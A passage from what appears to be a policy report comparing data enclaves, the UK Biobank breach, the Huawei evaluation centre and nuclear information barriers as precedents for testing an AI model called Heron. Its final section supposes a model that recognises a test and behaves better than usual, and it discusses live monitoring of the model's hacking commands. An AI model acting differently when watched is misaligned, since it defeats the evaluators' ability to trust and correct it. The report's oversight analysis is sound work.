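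The threshold used to be 5, which was too low. Rounding to the nearest 5 turns any count from 3 to 7 into a 5, but researchers had already removed counts up to 5, so a published 5 could only mean 6 or 7. With the threshold at 7, the lowest published count is 10, which could mean anything from 8 to 12. OpenSAFELY's *Updated disclosure control guidance* (2023) announced the higher threshold and made rounding compulsory. Rounding protects against comparisons between tables that a checker might miss, since a checker can't compare each new table with everything that other projects have published.

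Large counts can also reveal private information. If a table shows that all 40 patients in a group had a certain infection, it reveals each patient's diagnosis. Safe Researcher Training (2025), a British course, teaches people to look for this as well as for low counts and differencing. Results such as the coefficients of a statistical model are usually much safer, because they don't describe particular people.

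The minimum count allowed varies between centres. UK LLC's *Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* forbids any count below 10, including zero, while the *Introduction* from HIC, another research data service, sets the minimum at 5. The right number is partly a matter of judgement, and a regulator would have to choose its own.

Differencing could also affect Heron's test. Suppose the institute reports that Heron got 212 of 400 questions right, then withdraws a faulty question and reports 211 of 399. The company can then infer that Heron answered the withdrawn question correctly. This is harmless on its own, but a series of small corrections could reveal much of the answer sheet. The institute's reviewers therefore need a record of everything they have released.

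### How long the checks take

According to the Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025), OpenSAFELY's researchers check their own results and fill in a form that explains each file. Two checkers who have been trained and have passed an exam then review the files independently. Each checker can approve a file, ask for changes or reject it, and a file can leave only when both have approved it.

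Most checks take less than 30 minutes, and checkers complete most requests in under seven days, so most of the wait seems to come from queues and corrections. Seven days is tolerable in a medical study that lasts a year, but testers have sometimes had less than a week with a model, so the institute would need checkers on duty throughout the test.

HBS (2026), which handles health data in Northern Ireland, rejects results that its staff can't easily understand, because interpreting them takes time away from other projects.

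### The UK Biobank breach

UK Biobank, a charity that holds health data on 500,000 volunteers, said its access rules were in line with the Five Safes framework, including safe outputs. Since 2024 it had made most researchers work on its online platform, which blocked downloads of the original files. But researchers could still download their own results, and nobody checked whether a results file was really a copy of the records.

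In April 2026, an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that its data was for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace. The charity's oversight committee investigated three listings, one of which offered records on all 500,000 volunteers. In the committee's report (UK Biobank, 2026), two hospitals admit that someone outside the approved project used a registered colleague's login. The committee had no clear explanation for the remaining listing. It believes that the people involved in all three cases altered the records to export them, and that nobody bought the data. But it relied heavily on the hospitals' accounts and could verify little of them.

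UK Biobank banned the hospitals and closed the platform to everyone, which interrupted research around the world. Collins, UK Biobank's chief executive, promised in *UKB-RAP* (2026) to reopen it gradually from September, with no downloads at first. Limited manual checks would follow later in the year, and automated checks by early 2027. Researchers were still asking for access in mid-September. In November, Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported that the phased reopening would include stricter vetting of researchers and closer monitoring.

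An output check would probably have caught a table with half a million rows, but a patient thief with a borrowed login could still photograph the screen or take the data in small pieces. The committee is therefore too optimistic in saying that a breach like this should no longer be possible once there is a check. Its other recommendations, such as a dedicated security team and a review of how researchers get access, deal with these risks better.

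Removing names did not guarantee volunteers' anonymity. In March, before the sale came to light, the Guardian found that researchers had accidentally put UK Biobank data online dozens of times. According to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*, one file listed hospital diagnoses for more than 400,000 people. With one volunteer's consent, a reporter found that person's records using only a month and year of birth and details of a major operation.

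Older copies are harder to deal with. Until 2024, researchers could download most of the data to their own computers. UK Biobank now wants those copies deleted once projects end. It can ask for confirmation of deletion and audit some of the institutions, but it can't prove that nobody kept a file. The institute would have the same difficulty proving to Heron's developer that it had destroyed the weights.

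### Huawei's centre in Banbury

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre is closer to a test of Heron than a data enclave is, because the British government was checking the product of a company it had reasons to doubt, whereas a data enclave protects people who are not suspected of anything. Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer, was selling equipment to British telephone networks, and officials worried that China might use the equipment for spying or sabotage.

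The centre opened in 2010 in Banbury, Oxfordshire. It belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary (HCSEC Oversight Board, 2019), and Huawei paid for it and employed its staff. The staff needed high-level British security clearance and could examine source code that Huawei kept secret from its customers.

Huawei paid the centre's inspectors, which gave them a conflict of interest. In 2014 the government therefore set up an oversight board, chaired by a senior cybersecurity official, with members from the government, the telephone companies and Huawei. The board reported every year to the prime minister's National Security Adviser, and outside auditors checked whether the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters.

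The early reports were reassuring, but the board became more critical from 2018. Its 2019 report found "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering, according to Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019). British officials did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects. The board could offer only "limited assurance" that the risks were under control, according to *UK chides Huawei equipment security flaws, rules out Chinese state*, by Li and Soo. Huawei had also made no material progress on problems identified in earlier reports.

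In 2020 the HCSEC Oversight Board disclosed a flaw of "national significance" in equipment already in use. Converge Digest's *UK's Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation* adds that the board had seen nothing to give it confidence in Huawei's plan to improve. A year later, the board reported considerable progress on particular faults, but no overall improvement during 2020 towards the quality British officials expected (HCSEC Oversight Board, 2021).

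These reports embarrassed the company that was paying for the work, which is good evidence that inspectors can still report problems when the company funds them. But the clearances, the audits and the government's control of the board probably mattered a great deal. A testing firm that a developer hires on an ordinary contract has none of these protections.

### Matching the source code to the product

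The centre's engineers could read Huawei's source code, but telephone networks run the compiled program. The engineers needed reproducible builds to show that the two matched, but Huawei's products generally didn't have them.

Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems* quotes the board's 2018 report, which said the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency, intended all Huawei products in the UK to have "repeatable builds" so that the Banbury centre could "routinely" show that installed software matched the code it held. This was still an aim more than seven years after the centre opened. Huawei also had poor control over important components from other suppliers, which makes rebuilding harder. By 2021 the board was reporting progress on matching the files.

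The gap limited what the centre could conclude. A flaw found in the source code was probably in the product too, but finding nothing suspicious was much less useful, because the installed program might have contained something that the source code didn't.

Heron's weights are simpler to match because they don't have to be compiled before they run. But the institute would also have to match the commercial service's filters, hidden instructions and frequent updates. The Huawei experience suggests requiring a working method of comparison before the test starts, since a company has little reason to hurry once inspectors have begun without one.

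### What the government did with the findings

British telephone companies kept installing Huawei equipment as the board issued more warnings. In January 2020 the government limited Huawei to 35% of the outer parts of 5G networks and excluded it from their most sensitive parts. In July it banned the companies from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and ordered them to remove all such equipment from their networks by the end of 2027.

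The immediate reason for the ban was that the United States had restricted Huawei's supply of chips, and British officials concluded that they could no longer be confident about the security of equipment built with replacements. The centre's findings had informed earlier decisions, but they were not tied to specific penalties, so Huawei could receive several bad reports in a row and keep selling.

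This flexibility was useful because removing equipment from a national telephone network is slow and expensive, and many of the faults could be fixed. But nobody depends on a new AI model yet. Before testing Heron, the regulator could decide which results would delay its release, and the company would know what was at stake.

### A yes or no about a warhead

When a country promises to dismantle some of its nuclear warheads, inspectors from another country may need to check whether a sealed container holds a real one. A detector outside the container can identify plutonium because each form of it gives off gamma rays at characteristic energies. In 1989, American and Soviet scientists tried this on a warhead aboard a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea and detected its plutonium and uranium from outside the missile launcher.

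However, a full measurement can reveal details of the warhead's design, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers from helping other countries build such weapons. An *information barrier* solves this by analysing the measurement inside a closed device and showing only a yes or a no. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on the idea from 1996 to 2002. The UK and Norway began building a joint device in 2007 (Mykkeltveit, 2012).

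The British-Norwegian device checks whether plutonium-239 is present and whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above an agreed threshold, according to *Investigating the method of UK* (2019), by Reistad, Syed and colleagues. Weapons need plutonium with a high ratio. Suppose the two countries set the threshold at 9:

94% plutonium-239 and 6% plutonium-240: 94 / 6 = 15.7, so the device shows "yes"

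80% plutonium-239 and 20% plutonium-240: 80 / 20 = 4, so the device shows "no"

A sample with a ratio of 24 would also give a "yes", so the inspectors don't learn the exact composition.

The two countries also practised the inspection itself. *Presentation on the UK–Norway Initiative on Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Verification* (Reistad, Burjan and colleagues, 2009) describes a first exercise in December 2008, in which Norway played a nuclear power, the UK played a country without nuclear weapons, and a harmless radioactive source stood in for the plutonium. This exercise and a second one in 2010 tested *managed access*, in which the host escorts the inspectors and covers up whatever they must not see. Twelve countries without nuclear weapons discussed the work at a UK-Norway Initiative workshop in 2011.

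In *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies*, Syed, Hustveit and colleagues (2021) later applied the method to used reactor fuel, which contains plutonium. But no treaty yet relies on an information barrier to verify warheads, so it has never been tested against a government with a strong reason to cheat.

### Two sides and one instrument

The host worries that the inspectors have hidden a memory chip in the device to record the full measurement, while the inspectors worry that the host has rigged it to show "yes" whatever is in the container. They can't resolve either worry by taking the device apart afterwards, because by then it may contain secrets and the host won't let it leave.

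The UK and Norway tried to avoid this problem by designing the device together and keeping it simple and cheap. Chambers (2020) refers to "simple, and therefore trustable, technologies" in *Technical Challenges in Nuclear Disarmament Verification*. An engineer can check a small circuit board part by part, which nobody can do with a modern processor.

Cheap devices also allow random checks. Suppose the host supplies ten identical devices, and the inspectors pick one at random for the measurement and take the other nine apart. If the host has rigged one device, the inspectors have a 1 in 10 chance of using it, and otherwise they find it. If the host has rigged two or more, the inspectors find at least one. This works only if the inspectors can recognise a rigged device and both sides watch the chosen one until the measurement is over. The host would also want to examine a few devices, in case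 the inspectors had tampered with them.

A regulator could use the same method on the servers for a model test. It would be expensive, because a server with eight GPUs costs far more than a gamma-ray detector, and taking a chip apart destroys it. An AI chip also has billions of parts, so an inspector might not recognise a rigged chip even after taking it apart. Hardware enclaves rely on complicated chips that most users can't inspect, which is almost the opposite of the British-Norwegian approach.

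A "yes" also doesn't prove that the container holds a warhead, since a plain lump of the right plutonium would give the same answer. Inspectors therefore need seals, cameras and records to track the warhead from its missile to the dismantling hall. They could instead compare it with a reference warhead, but someone would first have to prove that the reference was genuine.

### Who keeps the object

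| | Research data enclave | Huawei centre | Information barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custody | The data's holder or its computing supplier | Huawei, under government oversight | The country that owns the warhead |
| What may leave | Tables and graphs, after a check | Reports to the government and telephone companies, with a public version | A yes or a no |
| Proof that inspectors tested the right object | Records of the data and code, and trust in the holder | A match between source code and installed software, which took years to develop | Seals, cameras and records |
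| Consequence of a bad result | Staff withhold an unsafe table; researchers who break the rules lose access | Warnings, but no automatic ban | A dispute between governments, not yet tried in practice |

Inspectors do not take the object away in any of these regimes, so the precedents support leaving Heron with its developer, or putting it in a facility that both sides guard, more than giving the government its own copy. The Huawei centre suggests that a company's building can be acceptable for a critical inspection if the government vets the staff and controls the oversight.

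The case for government custody is stronger when the holder has a reason to swap the item being inspected, as Heron's developer does, unlike a health service. Hosting the test prevents the company from changing the model partway through, but the company could still supply the wrong model at the start. The Huawei centre had a similar problem when it struggled to match the software it inspected to the software in use.

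### A secret that can be copied and can act

A warhead is hard to smuggle out of a facility, and someone who knows its design still needs plutonium to build one. Copying Heron's weights over an ordinary office network would take only about two hours, and the copy would work as well as the original. Health records are the closest precedent because they are just as easy to copy and just as hard to recall. UK Biobank learned that its data was for sale only when a stranger sent an email. A regulator that learned of stolen weights this way would probably be too late to stop their use.

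A yes-or-no result works for warheads because both sides know in advance what they want to measure. Testers examining Heron are also looking for dangers that nobody has predicted, and they may recognise one only by reading a strange answer. The institute could still use a barrier at the final step and tell outsiders only whether Heron stayed below an agreed limit. Its own staff and the engineers fixing Heron would need much more detail.

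A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual, whereas the objects in these precedents don't react to being inspected. Plutonium, for example, gives off the same gamma rays whether or not anyone is measuring them. Repeating a model's test in the same room won't necessarily expose the change in behaviour, even if the inspectors are honest and the seals are good.

Staff at a research centre can read a program before they let it run on confidential records. When the institute tests Heron's hacking skills, nobody can approve all the commands beforehand, because Heron writes them during the test in response to what it finds. The institute has to watch the commands as they run and be ready to stop them, whereas a data enclave can leave most of its checking until the results are ready.
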